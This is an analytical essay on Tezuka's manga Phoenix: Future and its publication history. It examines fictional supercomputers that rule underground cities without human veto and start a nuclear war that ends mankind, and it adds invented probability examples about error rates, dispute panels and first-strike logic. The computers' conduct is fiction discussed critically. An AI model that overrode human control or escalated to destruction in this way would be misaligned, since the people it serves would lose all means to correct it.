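# Governing supercomputers and machine-started nuclear war in Tezuka's Phoenix

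## What is Phoenix, and what happens in its Future chapter?

*Phoenix* (in Japanese *Hi no tori*, "firebird") is a series of twelve manga, or Japanese comics, by Osamu Tezuka (1928–1989). Tezuka trained as a doctor, drew more than 150,000 pages of comics, and created *Astro Boy*, whose animated version reached American television in 1963. He considered *Phoenix* his life's work but died before finishing it.

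*Future* (*Mirai-hen*) is the second of the twelve stories. In it, computers rule the last five cities on Earth, a quarrel between two of the computers turns into a nuclear war, and mankind dies out about halfway through the book.

### How the series fits together

Each story has its own plot and can be read alone, but the settings alternate between past and future. The first story, *Dawn*, takes place in ancient Japan, the second in the far future, and the third in a slightly less ancient Japan. Shaenon Garrity, in *House of 1000 Manga*, dates the stories of the past to the third, fourth, eighth, tenth, twelfth and fifteenth centuries, and those of the future to the thirty-fifth, twenty-sixth, twenty-fifth and twenty-second, in that order. Only the last story, *Sun*, breaks this pattern, with one plot in the seventh century and another in the twenty-first.

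The two lines were heading for the present, but Tezuka never drew the point where they would have met. He left an outline for one more story, "Earth", set in China in 1938. According to EBSCO's reference article *Phoenix (manga)*, it would have dealt with the Japanese army's conduct in Asia. Nobody knows how the whole series would have ended, and Garrity says Tezuka may not have had a particular ending in mind.

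The firebird connects the stories. Whoever drinks its blood lives forever, so queens, kings and hunters chase it across the centuries, and most of them ruin themselves and other people. In *Tezuka Osamu's Circle of Life*, the historian Clinton Godart (2013) reads the bird as a symbol of life itself, which is one and eternal and which every creature already shares.

Characters also return through rebirth, most often Saruta, a man with a huge, lumpy nose. In *Dawn* he is Sarutahiko, an officer in Queen Himiko's army; in *Future*, more than three thousand years later, he is a scientist. Apart from rebirth, Tezuka treated his characters as a company of actors and cast them in new roles from one work to another, a habit his readers call the Star System. Rock, the official who hunts the lovers in *Future*, is one of these actors.

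Tezuka started *Phoenix* three times. He began it in 1954 in a boys' magazine, *Manga Shōnen*, but did not finish the story. Two years later he tried again in a girls' magazine, with romances set in Egypt, Greece and Rome. The version that lasted began in January 1967 in *COM*, a magazine he had founded, according to EBSCO, as a platform for experimental work. *Dawn* ran there until November of that year. *Future* followed from December 1967 to September 1968, according to the official Tezuka website's page on *Phoenix*. The National Diet Library's catalogue entry *火の鳥 第2部 未来編* lists a 298-page book edition released by *COM*'s publisher in March 1971.

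### The story

In the year 3404, the Earth's surface is almost uninhabitable, and the remaining humans live in five underground cities. Masato Yamanobe, a space patrolman, lives in Yamato, a city controlled by a giant computer called Hallelujah. His companion Tamami is a Moopie, an alien that can take any shape and draw people into shared visions. The comics blogger Derik Badman recounts in *Phoenix Volume 2* that Hallelujah has ordered the killing of all Moopies. When Masato's superior, Rock, discovers Tamami, Masato refuses to kill her, and the two escape to the surface. The Phoenix guides them to the dome of Dr. Saruta, who is trying to bring back extinct creatures by growing them in glass tubes, but the creatures die as soon as he lets them out.

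During the commotion over the escape, Hallelujah quarrels with the computer of Lengud, another city, and a nuclear war destroys all five cities. Godart counts four survivors: Masato, Tamami, Saruta and an enemy of Masato's (presumably Rock). All die except Masato, whom the Phoenix has made immortal to watch over the Earth until life returns.

Masato waits alone for ages. In Badman's summary, he tries to make robots, then living things, and finally releases carbon, hydrogen and oxygen into the ocean and leaves the rest to evolution. His body wears away, but he keeps watching. Intelligent slugs evolve, build cities and wipe themselves out. Then humans reappear and take him for God. The Phoenix invites him into its own body, where he finds Tamami and merges with her. The story ends with a man trying to kill the Phoenix.

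### The end that is also a beginning

That last scene returns to the beginning of the series. *Dawn*, the first volume, starts with a hunt for the firebird, and Badman identifies the man at the close of *Future* as the hunter from that volume. *Future* depicts the end of mankind and is chronologically the final story, although Tezuka drew it second and spent the next twenty years filling in what came before it. But because its closing pages lead back into *Dawn*, *Dawn* can follow *Future* as easily as precede it.

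Badman reads this in two ways. If *Future* is the end of a series told out of order, the new mankind offers hope after a long history of suffering. If it is a reset point on a circle, mankind has passed through it many times without yet overcoming its mistakes. The circular reading is bleaker, but it seems the better one. In Godart's account, the Phoenix laments at the close that mankind goes wrong *every* time it evolves, which makes little sense unless there were earlier rounds. The bird still hopes that this time will be different, but the story doesn't settle whether it will be.

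Godart quotes the Phoenix's great speech to Masato from pages 145 to 151 of a Japanese paperback, and the bird's parting words from page 282. The computers, the chase and the war therefore fill roughly the first half of *Future*, and the second half has no governing machines.

A vision connects the two halves. The Phoenix shows Masato the smallest particle of matter, which is structured like a solar system and has a living being at its nucleus. That being is made of cells, which are again made of particles. The bird then takes him outwards, where the whole universe is only a particle, many universes make up something like a cell, and the cells make up a living being. Tezuka calls this "cosmozone", which he writes with the characters for "universe" and "life". Godart reads the passage as a plain rejection of the view that life is a by-product of dead matter. The vision also makes the war seem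 smaller. In the bird's account, the loss of five cities and a species was a disorder in one small part of something alive.

Tezuka then has to depict a span of time longer than any ordinary lifetime. Publishers Weekly's 2002 review, *Phoenix*, puts it at millions of years, while Yokoso Japan's summary, *Phoenix* (2025), puts it at billions. Badman describes one of Tezuka's techniques for showing this. Comics normally move a figure against a fixed background, but here the dome stays still from panel to panel while the land around it changes, so the reader has to read the sequence as time passing.

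### "Electronic brain"

The "electronic brain" that manages the cities in the 2025 summary is the same machine that most English accounts call a computer. *Denshi zunō*, literally "electronic brain", was a common Japanese term for a computer when Tezuka drew the story, and English-language newspapers had used the same figure of speech in the early years of computing. The term suits Hallelujah, which gives orders, because "brain" suggests thinking and deciding rather than just calculating. The machine is best pictured as 1960s hardware, one large central computer rather than a network or a program that runs on many devices.

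The same summary puts all five cities under a single electronic brain, which cannot be right because the war begins when the computers of two cities quarrel.

### Slips in circulation

Many English readers first learn about *Future* from reviews and summaries, which contain mistakes that get copied. The most common mistakes concern the date. The story is set in 3404, as the official *Phoenix* page, Badman, and the publisher of the next English edition all state. Publishers Weekly gives the year as 3034, which looks like a misprint. Garrity correctly places the story in the thirty-fifth century in her entry on it, but places it in the thirty-third in a later passing remark.

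Sources also use different names for the same city and characters. Badman calls Masato's city Nippon, while the official page calls it "Megalopolis Yamato", and he spells Rock as Roc. Mike Crandol writes "Tamani" for Tamami in the review *Phoenix*, and Godart writes "nupi" for Moopie in an article that is otherwise the most careful treatment of the story's ideas.

Penguin Random House makes a more misleading error on its page for the new edition, where it describes Rock as ready to chase the couple "across the galaxy". In the official summary, the couple stay on Earth, where they cross deserted land and end up at a dome on the surface. The distance matters to the plot because the fugitives have to be near enough for two neighbouring powers to quarrel over the affair.

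The accounts differ on what first ruined the Earth's surface, and none is plainly wrong. Publishers Weekly attributes the ruin to a series of wars. Godart describes the landscape the lovers cross as a nuclear winter, the long cold that follows a nuclear war, even though the story's war has not yet happened. Badman finds only unnamed calamities and assumes from Tezuka's other work that humans caused them. The official page describes the Earth only as dying.

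### The English editions

The English translation was made long before it was published. Frederik Schodt, an American student in Tokyo in the early 1970s, got to know *Phoenix* when a friend in his dormitory lent him five volumes. He later formed a translation group, Dadakai, with Jared Cook, Shinji Sakamoto and Midori Ueda, and in 1977 they went to Tezuka's company to propose an English version. They did not expect to see Tezuka, but Schodt says in a nippon.com interview, *Manga Ambassador Frederik Schodt*, that Tezuka walked in during the meeting, asked what they wanted and agreed on the spot.

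Penguin Random House says the company "commissioned" the translation. The company did contract for it, but the idea came from the translators. Cook told Otaku USA Magazine that the deal was almost comical: the translators got a complete set of Tezuka's works, a small stipend, and the use of the office copying machine. They photocopied the pages, whited out the speech balloons, and wrote in the English by hand. They finished five volumes this way, including *Future*, but no publisher in the English-speaking world wanted them.

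The pages stayed in Tezuka's archive for about a quarter of a century. The American publisher Viz was about to pay for a new translation of *Phoenix* when Schodt heard of the plan, and he and Cook called to say that one already existed. Viz published *Future* first, in 2002, as a large separate volume titled *A Tale of the Future*. According to Garrity, this was a test run, and Viz was counting on the story to impress people enough to sell the rest. *Dawn* followed in 2003, and Schodt and Cook went on to translate the remaining seven volumes. Viz reissued *Future* as volume 2 in December 2004, in a smaller format of 304 pages, and completed the series in 2008. Viz mirrored the Japanese pages so that they read from left to right.

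Those printed volumes have long been out of print. At Anime Expo in Los Angeles in July 2026, Kodansha (2026) announced a new hardcover, the *Phoenix Deluxe Edition*, for spring 2027. Its 670-page first volume combines *Dawn* and *Future* and uses the Dadakai translation, which Schodt and Cook have helped to update. The art follows a 2020 Japanese restoration that aims to reproduce the pages as they first appeared in *COM*, including passages in two, three and four colours that later editions had dropped.

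## How do the computers govern the cities?

The computer Hallelujah gives orders, and people carry them out. It decides that all Moopies must die, Rock passes the order down, and Masato is supposed to kill them.

Four episodes show how the computers govern, all concerning Yamato. Lengud also has a ruling computer, but the story shows so little of life outside Yamato that one Goodreads reader (2022) regretted not seeing more of the other cities.

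### The order to kill the Moopies

Badman gives no reason for Hallelujah's order, but other accounts do. According to Publishers Weekly's *Phoenix*, Moopies have to die because they can induce hallucinogenic fantasies, and Penguin Random House likewise traces the ban to their power over human perception. Crandol's *Phoenix* is the most specific, and on its account the ban is a drug law enforced by exterminating the source. People in the underground cities still long for the Earth they lost, and the Moopies can bring its past to life for them in visions more addictive than the deadliest drugs.

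In Garrity's summary, by contrast, humans raise Moopies as perfect companions, and Masato's society forbids only falling in love with one. The two versions could both be true if Moopies were legal companions until Hallelujah turned against them, but that sequence is a guess.

The campaign is nearly over when the story begins. Crandol calls Tamami the last Moopie, so many people must already have obeyed the order Masato receives.

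Rock needs no persuading. Penguin Random House describes him as ruthless, ambitious and obsessed with stopping the slide of human culture into decadence. According to a fan page, TV Tropes' *Headscratchers / Phoenix (1954)*, he states outright that Tamami isn't human and more or less considers her an animal. He apparently still holds this view after the war, when he is planning to restart the human race and no longer has Hallelujah to obey.

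This makes the Moopie ban poor evidence of who really rules Yamato. Because the computer and the official want the same thing, an outsider watching the killings couldn't tell whether Rock was serving the machine or using it. Some accounts leave the machine out of this part of the story. Crandol describes "the government" hunting the Moopies. The official Tezuka page, *Phoenix*, describes "the authorities" searching for Masato and never mentions a computer.

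### The mayor, the clothes and the food

Yamato also has a mayor. Badman recounts an argument between the mayor and Rock over people who wear nostalgic clothing and over what people may eat, but doesn't report which side each man takes. Rock presumably opposes the clothing, since a fashion for old clothes looks very much like the decadence he wants to stop, and the mayor is presumably more lenient.

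The quarrel over old clothes and the extermination of the Moopies probably belong to one policy, though the quarrel seems petty by comparison. Old clothes and the Moopies' visions both turn people towards the past, so a regime that regards longing for the past as a threat would want to suppress them. Crandol reads the ban in this way, as a jab at a Japan torn between nostalgia and headlong modernization.

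Penguin Random House calls Yamato a "totalitarian, machine-run society". The dispute over clothes and food justifies the word "totalitarian" because it shows the government claiming authority over private life. The killings alone would not justify it, since many dictatorships kill people they regard as dangerous but otherwise leave the population to its own habits.

The mayor argues with Rock, who carries out the computer's orders, rather than with the computer itself, and nothing in Badman's account suggests that Rock punishes him for it. Hallelujah may have already ruled on clothes and food, in which case the two men are arguing over how strictly to apply the ruling, or it may have left such things to the humans. Badman mentions the scene directly after saying that Hallelujah regulates the city, which favours the first reading. The second would hardly improve the mayor's position, because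 the machine would still settle questions of life and death.

### The break-up

Hallelujah also orders Rock to leave his girlfriend, and he does. Badman reproduces the page where they break up (page 90 of the Viz edition). Tezuka has the noise of a passing train cover everything they say except the woman's repeated "no", and conveys the rest through body language. Rock stands straight and still with his hands in his pockets while she cries and kisses him. On the next page, he pushes her away.

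Badman sees a contrast between a man who has become like a machine and a woman who is still human. The drowned-out dialogue adds to this contrast because Rock, unlike most people who end a relationship, has no reasons of his own to give. Hallelujah made the decision, so under the noise Rock is either reporting the order or making up an excuse to hide it, and the reader can't tell which from this page. Tezuka can cover the words because they don't change what happens, and neither does the woman's refusal, the only word he leaves legible.

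Later Rock gets angry at the computer. Badman explains that Rock hadn't wanted to leave her but followed orders. His anger complicates the comparison with a machine, which would have had nothing to be angry about. It also shows how little Hallelujah needs from its officials. Rock can disagree with the order and resent it as long as he carries it out, and he objects only after he has done so.

The city's ruling computer may care whom an official loves because it wants an officer without distractions, or because it has plans for which people should form couples. Badman mentions no reason, and Rock apparently obeyed with or without one.

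The break-up scene is the best evidence of who holds power in Yamato. It is much stronger evidence than the campaign against the Moopies, where Rock's orders match his own convictions. Here Hallelujah orders him to give up his girlfriend, a matter that is very important to him and can hardly affect public safety, and he obeys against his own wishes. He would not have had to do so if he were the real ruler and Hallelujah his instrument.

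### Masato's refusal

Masato doesn't refuse at once. Crandol notes that he seriously considers killing Tamami for a while, although she has become as close to him as a wife. Then he finds that he can't. In lines Badman quotes from page 25, he tells her in tears that he has long been cold-hearted, "a machine… like Roc!", and that she has finally made him think like a human. Badman points out the irony that it takes an alien to do this.

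Masato compares Rock to a machine sixty-five pages before the break-up, so readers already have his judgment in mind when they reach the train scene. Rock's behaviour there confirms it, though his later anger partly contradicts it. Masato makes the same criticism of himself, since until that moment he too was an official who did what he was told.

Masato's refusal keeps Tamami alive for the time being, but Hallelujah doesn't withdraw the order, and the couple have to flee. Badman also reproduces a fist fight between Masato and Rock from page 118. A real veto would have let Masato keep Tamami at home and stay in his job. He can only refuse to carry out the order himself, and someone else will then try to do it.

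Even so, the refusal shows a weakness in this kind of government. In every scene Badman describes before the war, Hallelujah acts through people. It needs somebody to deliver the order and somebody to carry it out, and either can refuse. The regime is stable only as long as refusals are rare, and Rock's obedience to an order he hates suggests that they are very rare.

### A ruler that cannot be wrong

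Publishers Weekly says that "infallible computers" rule the five cities. "Infallible" must describe a doctrine held by people or machines in the story, because the computers go on to destroy the cities and themselves.

Goodreads readers remember the doctrine of infallibility in both forms. One, writing in Icelandic (2018), describes computers that have taken over as leaders, each convinced of its own infallibility. Another, Joolz (2026), writes that everyone seems to be fine with machines controlling the whole society, and that the machine is never wrong. This is weak evidence, because neither reader quotes a line or gives a page. Badman, whose account of the plot is much fuller, doesn't mention the doctrine and says the computers seem "completely irrational". But it would be odd for a trade reviewer and two readers, writing many years apart, to report the same idea if the chapter contained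 nothing like it.

Infallibility is a stronger claim than finality. A country's highest court has the last word because somebody must, and everyone has to comply with its judgment. But nobody supposes that its judges can't make mistakes, so lawyers may still write that a judgment was wrong, and a later court may overturn it.

Under the doctrine that the ruler can't make mistakes, procedures for correcting them are pointless. An appeal is a request to check whether a decision was wrong, so there are no grounds for one, and the regime doesn't have to forbid it. In Badman's account, neither Rock nor Masato asks Hallelujah to reconsider. Rock obeys and gets angry, and Masato runs away.

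Correction suffers as well, and this hurts the machine along with everybody else. Suppose that Hallelujah sets a diet and people fall ill on it. An official who believes that the computer can't err will look for the fault in the kitchens, or in the people who ate something else in secret. He won't report that the diet was a bad idea, because in his view that can't be the explanation. Hallelujah would then go on prescribing the same diet, on the strength of reports that leave out the one fact it needs. A computer that started out nearly perfect would get worse under these conditions, and nobody would be in a position to notice. (The example is invented, but the scenes contain nobody whose job is to tell Hallelujah that it has made a mistake.)

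Finally, if the order is right by definition, anyone who objects must be confused, disloyal or unwell. The Moopie ban makes objections especially easy to dismiss. Because Moopies alter perception, an official can claim that anyone who defends one is already under its influence. Masato says that Tamami has made him think like a human, and someone who accepted the doctrine could take this as an admission that she has drugged him.

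The computers' rule has a religious quality, and the name suggests that Tezuka intended it, since "hallelujah" is Hebrew for "praise God". A third Goodreads reader (2022) compares the computers to the oracle in *Dawn*, presumably meaning Himiko, whom Garrity describes as a vain priestess and queen. The comparison fits the way people obey the computers. People obey an oracle because they believe it knows things they can't check, and they would hardly think of asking for its reasoning.

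The doctrine more or less works when there is only one computer to obey, but it provides no way to settle a disagreement between two, as happens when Hallelujah and Lengud's computer quarrel.

### Advice, veto and sole decision

A state can involve a machine in its decisions in at least three ways, and a phrase like "ruled by computers" can hide the differences between them.

The machine can advise by analyzing a question and recommending an answer. A person then weighs the recommendation along with other considerations and decides, and nothing happens unless that person acts.

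The machine can decide subject to a human veto, so its decision takes effect unless somebody with the authority to stop it does so in time.

The machine can also decide alone, and no person has the authority to stop it, although people may still have to carry out the decision. The last two arrangements both delegate judgment, meaning that the machine settles the question, while under the first a person still does.

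Rock's break-up fits only the third arrangement. If Hallelujah only advised, Rock could have ignored its advice to be single, since he didn't want to leave his girlfriend. If he or anyone he could turn to had a veto, he could have contested the order before the meeting by the train. Instead, he obeys and rages afterwards. The kill order also supports this reading, since no account describes a human approving it, and Masato's refusal doesn't suspend it.

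The mayor is the main evidence that the computer doesn't rule alone. A city that still has a mayor, and in which he can quarrel openly with the computer's enforcer, may also have kept some human control over the computer. He may hold a formal veto, but the only good reason to use it would be that a decision was wrong. If Yamato believes that Hallelujah can't be wrong, the veto would be only a formality, and in practice the machine would decide alone.

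A zealous official like Rock can influence how the city applies a computer's decisions by pursuing some orders harder than others, and he probably does this with the Moopies. But he can't make the decisions himself, as he finds out when Hallelujah starts making them about his own life.

Hallelujah therefore belongs in the third group, as a machine that decides alone and relies on people to carry out its decisions. This holds for the questions in the scenes, which range from genocide to a love affair. The evidence is less clear on clothes and food, because Badman's account doesn't establish whether Hallelujah had already ruled when the mayor and Rock began to argue.

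### Why did people hand over power?

Badman, Crandol, Publishers Weekly and Penguin Random House all begin their accounts with the machines already in charge or the ban already in force. None of them explains how this happened, whether by vote, treaty or coup, and none mentions anyone who remembers a time before Hallelujah.

A few phrases suggest that people consent to the computers' rule. In a post on *Resurrection*, a later story in the series, Badman writes that in *Future* man is dehumanized by computers "he lets control" the underground cities. Joolz also remarks that everyone seems fine with the arrangement. But the Icelandic reader's phrase, that the computers have taken over as leaders, could equally describe a seizure of power. And people who have grown up under a government may accept it without anyone having chosen it.

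Survival is an obvious motive for letting computers govern the cities. Garrity describes the cities as overcrowded, high-tech and closed off from the natural world, so their air, water and food would need constant management. People who trusted a computer to manage these might well come to trust it with the law. This is only an inference from the setting, and no reviewer reports that Tezuka gives it as the reason.

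The other possible cause of computer rule is the decline that worries Rock. By 3404 humanity is past its peak, and people who had lost confidence in their own judgment might have been glad to let a machine judge for them. Rock's obsession at least shows how an official could justify strict rule to himself once it existed, as a way to keep culture from sliding into decadence. But the rule could also have caused the decline. People who can't freely choose their clothes, food or partners have little left to make a culture out of, and they may turn to the past because they have nothing to do in the present. Crandol writes that mankind has "flourished" underground, so the decline doesn't seem to be in the standard of living.

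Tezuka's readers would have found the idea of decline familiar. Godart traces a widespread belief among Japanese intellectuals, from the late Meiji period (which ended in 1912) onwards, that biological and social progress inevitably leads to decline. Such a decline doesn't need a culprit, and policing would not stop it. The belief drew on scientific theories and on the old Buddhist teaching of *mappō*, an age of decline, and Godart finds strong echoes of it in *Phoenix*.

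In Godart's summary, the Phoenix tells Dr. Saruta before the war that the Earth is sick and that human civilization is the disease. Rock and the Phoenix agree that something is badly wrong, but Rock wants to save the civilization that the Phoenix blames. In the Phoenix's view, nostalgic clothes would be a minor symptom at most, and banning them would not cure the disease.

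## How does a dispute over two fugitives become a nuclear war?

Masato and Tamami's escape leads to a quarrel between Hallelujah and the computer of Lengud. Neither machine gives way, and the quarrel grows into a nuclear war in which the five cities destroy one another. The machines deadlock probably because each city believes its own computer can't be wrong. Neither computer can back down without showing that it was fallible, and no higher authority can settle the dispute. But a deadlock doesn't have to lead to war, and the step from one to the other is the weakest part of the plot.

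### From the escape to the bombs

The dispute starts as a police search for Masato. On the official Tezuka page, the war begins "meanwhile", right after the sentence in which the couple reach Dr. Saruta's dome, so they are probably already there when it starts.

Badman is the only reviewer who names both sides. He thinks Lengud is a counterpart of Moscow because of a map in the book, although the name sounds more like Leningrad. Either way, the dispute is between a Japanese city and a Russian one.

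The computers make the decision to go to war. Badman writes that they explicitly cause the destruction, and none of the reviewers describes a cabinet meeting, a vote or a human order to attack. The reviewers also don't explain how the decision was carried out. Until then, Hallelujah has needed officials to carry out its orders, even to kill a single Moopie. If officers had to launch the missiles, each could have refused, as Masato did, but nobody had that chance if the computers launched them directly.

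No reviewer reports that any person tried to stop the war. This is weak evidence that nobody did, since most of the reviews are short and skip much larger parts of the book. But Badman also remarks that Tezuka doesn't dwell on how the computers came to start the war, so a long scene of people pleading with them is unlikely. The obvious person to try would have been Yamato's mayor, who was at least willing to argue with Rock about clothes and food. Rock may not have been in the city. If he is the enemy of Masato's whom Godart counts among the four survivors, he must have left Yamato before the end, perhaps to pursue the couple.

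The cities "blow each other up", according to Publishers Weekly, and in Yokoso Japan's summary all five enter into total war. According to Flickside's *The Manga That Changed Me*, the war wipes out nearly all life on Earth. The war seems to be over quickly. Melos Han-Tani, a Goodreads reader, found it grim, nuts and funny to see the last five human colonies "just explode like that".

### The gaps in the accounts

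Lengud's computer may be called Danuva, but this is unconfirmed because Badman, the official page and the other reviews don't name the computer.

It is also uncertain what the two computers quarrel about, because Badman gives only the occasion, the excitement over the escape. The natural guess is that they rule differently on what should happen to Masato, or to both fugitives. He is an officer of Yamato's space forces, and she is, according to Crandol, the last Moopie. Badman attributes the order to kill the Moopies to Hallelujah alone, so sheltering one may have been legal in Lengud. But the reviews don't rule out a more mundane quarrel, such as one over whether Yamato's patrols could chase the couple across Lengud's territory.

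The hardest part to explain is why the other three cities die too. In Badman's account, the people of the five cities die in nuclear attacks on each other, so the three must have been targets, and probably attackers, rather than victims of fallout from somebody else's war. They may have been allied with one side or the other, or their computers may have detected missiles in the air and fired before determining where the missiles were headed.

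A third possibility would follow from the belief that the computers are infallible. Suppose somebody asked a third city's computer whether Yamato should get Masato back. Either answer would declare one of its neighbours wrong, and if people regard this computer as infallible too, it couldn't take the answer back. Neutral cities would then have joined the quarrel merely by giving an opinion. This is a guess, and no reviewer mentions the other three computers' opinions.

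### Why neither computer can back down

Only the Icelandic reader on Goodreads connects the doctrine of infallibility with the war, and a single reader's remark is weak evidence. The following explanation is therefore a reconstruction, though it fits everything in the fuller accounts.

If Hallelujah rules that Masato must return to Yamato and Lengud's computer rules that he must not, the rulings cannot both be correct, so at least one of the computers is fallible. An outsider who heard both rulings would know this without knowing which computer was wrong.

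People in Yamato would reach a different conclusion, because they apply the doctrine only to Hallelujah. They assume Hallelujah is right, so if Lengud's computer contradicts it, Lengud's computer must be wrong. People in Lengud reason the same way about their own computer. The logic is valid in both cities, but it starts from a premise that neither checks. The disagreement ought to make them check it, but it only confirms each city's low opinion of the other's machine.

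Two doctors who read the same X-ray differently both have a reason to look at it again, but a city that is certain its computer is right has no reason to recheck the answer. It concludes instead that the neighbouring computer is defective or lying. Because that computer has nuclear weapons, the disagreement becomes a matter of security, even though it began over two runaways.

Hallelujah would lose more than the fugitives by conceding. If it admitted that it had misjudged Masato's case, Rock would have every reason to ask whether it had also been wrong to make him leave his girlfriend. Masato and Tamami hardly matter by this point, because the computers are now disputing their right to rule. A ruler will take risks to defend that right that it would never take to recover one deserter.

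This is a common pattern in escalation, in which a dispute grows step by step into a larger or more violent one. The parties keep raising the stakes because they come to care about not losing, and they stop paying attention to what they first disagreed about.

Somebody with authority over both cities could still end the quarrel, but no reviewer mentions a council of the five cities, a treaty or a court. Tezuka had used a neutral mediator to settle a conflict in an earlier work. In the first *Astro Boy* story, as Yuki Tanaka recounts in *War and Peace in the Art of Tezuka Osamu* (2010), the people of Earth fight over food with alien refugees who look almost exactly like them. The robot boy can mediate because he has no double among the aliens and belongs to neither side. He arranges for half the humans and half the aliens to leave together and find another planet.

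In Tezuka's earlier *The Future World* (1951), the human leaders of two nuclear powers go to war and agree on peace only once both countries are almost completely destroyed. The computers in *Future* never agree on peace. They also don't join forces against mankind, as rival computers do in some other fiction.

### A worked example: two very good computers

The dispute can become a nuclear war even if the computers judge well. The following example and its numbers were invented for this report and do not come from the manga.

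Yamato and Lengud put the same 10,000 yes-or-no questions to their computers. Each computer gets 1 in 1,000 wrong. The errors are independent, so a mistake by one computer doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

The computers disagree whenever exactly one of them errs. The chance that Hallelujah errs on a given question and Lengud's computer doesn't is 0.001 × 0.999, and the chance of the reverse is the same. Over all the questions this gives

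2 × 0.001 × 0.999 × 10,000 = 19.98,

or about 20 disagreements. At one shared question a day, 10,000 questions take a little over 27 years, and the cities fall out about every sixteen months.

In each of those 20 cases, exactly one computer is wrong, and since the two are equally reliable, it is Hallelujah about half the time. So anyone who knew only that the two had disagreed should give Hallelujah an even chance of being right, although it is right 999 times in 1,000 overall. People in Yamato, who have watched it succeed for years, would find this very hard to believe.

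If each city obeys its own computer, nothing goes wrong between them in about 9,980 cases. In the other 20, the cities act on opposite verdicts, and each city's verdict is wrong about 10 times. Most of these quarrels would presumably fade away. But if only one in a hundred led to war, the chance of at least one war over the whole period would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, even though the computers agree 99.8 percent of the time.

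The cities could instead send every disagreement between their computers to a joint panel of people and promise to accept its decision. The panel would hear about 20 cases in 27 years, and the computers would settle the rest. Even a panel that tossed a coin would be wrong in only about 10 of the 20, which is no worse than following either computer, and both cities would act on the same verdict. A panel that was right four times out of five would be wrong in only about 4. The panel's members can therefore be far worse judges than the computers in general and still help, because they hear only the cases in which each computer is as likely to be wrong as right.

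For this to work, the panel needs authority over both cities. If each city appointed its own panel, the two could contradict each other just as the computers do. And members who believed their city's computer was infallible would always side with it.

The panel also catches only those errors that cause a disagreement. If the computers' errors are independent, both are wrong together in one case in a million, which hardly matters over 10,000 questions. But if Lengud had installed an exact copy of Hallelujah, the two would make the same 10 mistakes and the panel would never meet. The cities would live in peace, but they would have even less reason to doubt their machines, because no disagreement would show that a computer was wrong.

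Yamato and Lengud could also have asked the computers of the other three cities to decide between them by majority vote. If those computers were equally reliable and erred independently, the majority would be wrong only when at least two of the three erred at once, about 3 times in a million. This is easily the most accurate of the arrangements considered here, and the cities already had the computers for it. But Yamato and Lengud would each have had to accept a vote against their own computer, which a city that believes its computer infallible won't do.

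### When neither computer has made a mistake

Many political questions, including what to do with a fugitive, have no right answer. The example assumes that every question has one and that a computer that misses it has made a mistake.

Suppose both computers know all the facts of Masato's case and reason perfectly, but have different aims. (These aims are invented, like the numbers above.) Hallelujah is supposed to keep Yamato orderly. An officer who has run off with a forbidden creature sets a bad example, so Hallelujah wants him back. Lengud's computer is supposed to make Lengud strong. It would value an officer who knows a rival's defences, and perhaps also a creature that can alter what people perceive, so it wants to keep them. Neither computer has made a mistake, so making them more accurate wouldn't settle the disagreement. If the cities' interests conflicted in this way on even 1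 percent of the 10,000 shared questions, that would add about 100 disputes to the 20.

Such disputes are easier to settle in one respect, because a ruler can give something up in a bargain without admitting a mistake. Hallelujah could let Lengud keep Tamami if Lengud sent Masato home, or let both go in return for something it wanted more, and still claim to have been right. Since a nuclear war would harm both cities far more than losing two fugitives would, there must have been some bargain that suited both better than fighting.

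An infallible ruler can easily shut itself out of such bargains, though. Hallelujah can settle for less if it says only that it wants Masato, but if it announces that his return is the correct decision, settling for less means accepting an incorrect one. A regime used to presenting everything its computer decides as the right answer will probably present its demands on other cities the same way, and a conflict of interests then becomes as hard to compromise on as a dispute over facts.

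### Is the war simply illogical?

Badman finds the war unconvincing. He calls the way the computers start it "completely illogical" and compares them to madmen. He also sees in it the classic fear that computers will act on some crazy logic of their own.

Calling the computers' logic crazy is a different complaint from calling the computers mad. A computer with a crazy logic might reason soundly from an aim no human would share, such as making its verdict prevail even if nobody is left to obey it. Such a machine would be horrifying, but a reader could understand each of its steps. If the computers are mad, their decisions don't follow from anything, and the war is as arbitrary a way to end the world as a meteorite.

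The doctrine of infallibility answers part of the objection by explaining the quarrel. It gives each computer, and each city, reason to treat the other as defective and never to concede. Without the doctrine, the two machines would seem deranged for choosing to fight rather than reconsider.

Fear of being hit first could turn stubbornness into a nuclear attack. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Hallelujah values continued peace at 100, a war in which it strikes first and Yamato survives with heavy damage at 40, and a war in which Lengud strikes first at 0. If the chance that Lengud will strike is *p*, waiting is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) and striking is worth 40, so striking is the better choice if *p* is above 60 percent. Normally *p* would be far lower. But Lengud regards Hallelujah as a defective machine with nuclear weapons, Hallelujah knows this, and it can work out that Lengud's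 computer is making the same calculation about Yamato. Each computer's fear makes it more likely to strike, which gives the other more to fear, so the two could start a war even if both were sane.

The figure of 40 is too high. In Badman's account the computers destroy everyone, including themselves, so striking first was worth nothing. A computer that had foreseen this would have gained nothing by attacking, even if it was sure the other side was about to attack. If the computers wanted to survive, the one that struck first must have wrongly expected to survive the war. This mistake is much worse than any that either computer could have made about Masato. The doctrine also makes such a mistake hard to catch, because nobody in a city that considers its computer infallible has any reason to check its forecasts.

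The computers could have started the war without being mad, if they were stubborn for reasons that made sense inside each city, had good reason to fear each other, and misjudged what a nuclear war would do. But readers have to build this defence of Tezuka's plot themselves, and it leaves a lot unexplained. Hallelujah could have closed its borders, threatened Lengud, or attacked a single target and waited, but no reviewer reports that it tried any of these. It is also unclear what part the other three cities played in the war.

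The escalation may have more to do with storytelling than with computers. Tezuka needs an empty Earth by the middle of the book because the second half is about how life begins again. In Badman's summary, the Phoenix comes to Masato at about this point and tells him that mankind was on a "mistaken course" and had to perish and start over. The war mainly connects the two halves of the story, and Tezuka doesn't linger on it.

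Readers disagree about whether the story's speed hurts it. On Goodreads, the reader who wanted to see more of the cities also complains that there is a great deal of death and destruction but never any reason to care, and that it all felt like a rush to the ending. Dias Wuri (2012) admires the speed, writing that the story moves so fast that there is no time to cry, yet the reader feels "a deep agony".

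## Does the story blame the machines or the people who obey them?

Tezuka blames both, but the second half of *Future* makes it hard to put most of the blame on the machines. The Phoenix condemns mankind before the computers go to war. Long after the computers are gone, another intelligent species destroys itself, and machines apparently play no part.

Reviewers explain the end of mankind in three ways. Badman thinks Tezuka is arguing against giving technology too much control over people's lives at the expense of their humanity. According to a 2024 post about volume 3 of *Phoenix* on the anime and manga blog Wrong Every Time, human shortsightedness and "distrust of the Other" are to blame. According to Flickside, the war is part of an endless cycle in which civilizations die and rise.

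The cyclical reading is compatible with either of the others, because a war can be part of a cycle and still have a cause. The readings from Badman and Wrong Every Time conflict, though, over whether the cities would have survived without the computers.

### Would people have fought anyway?
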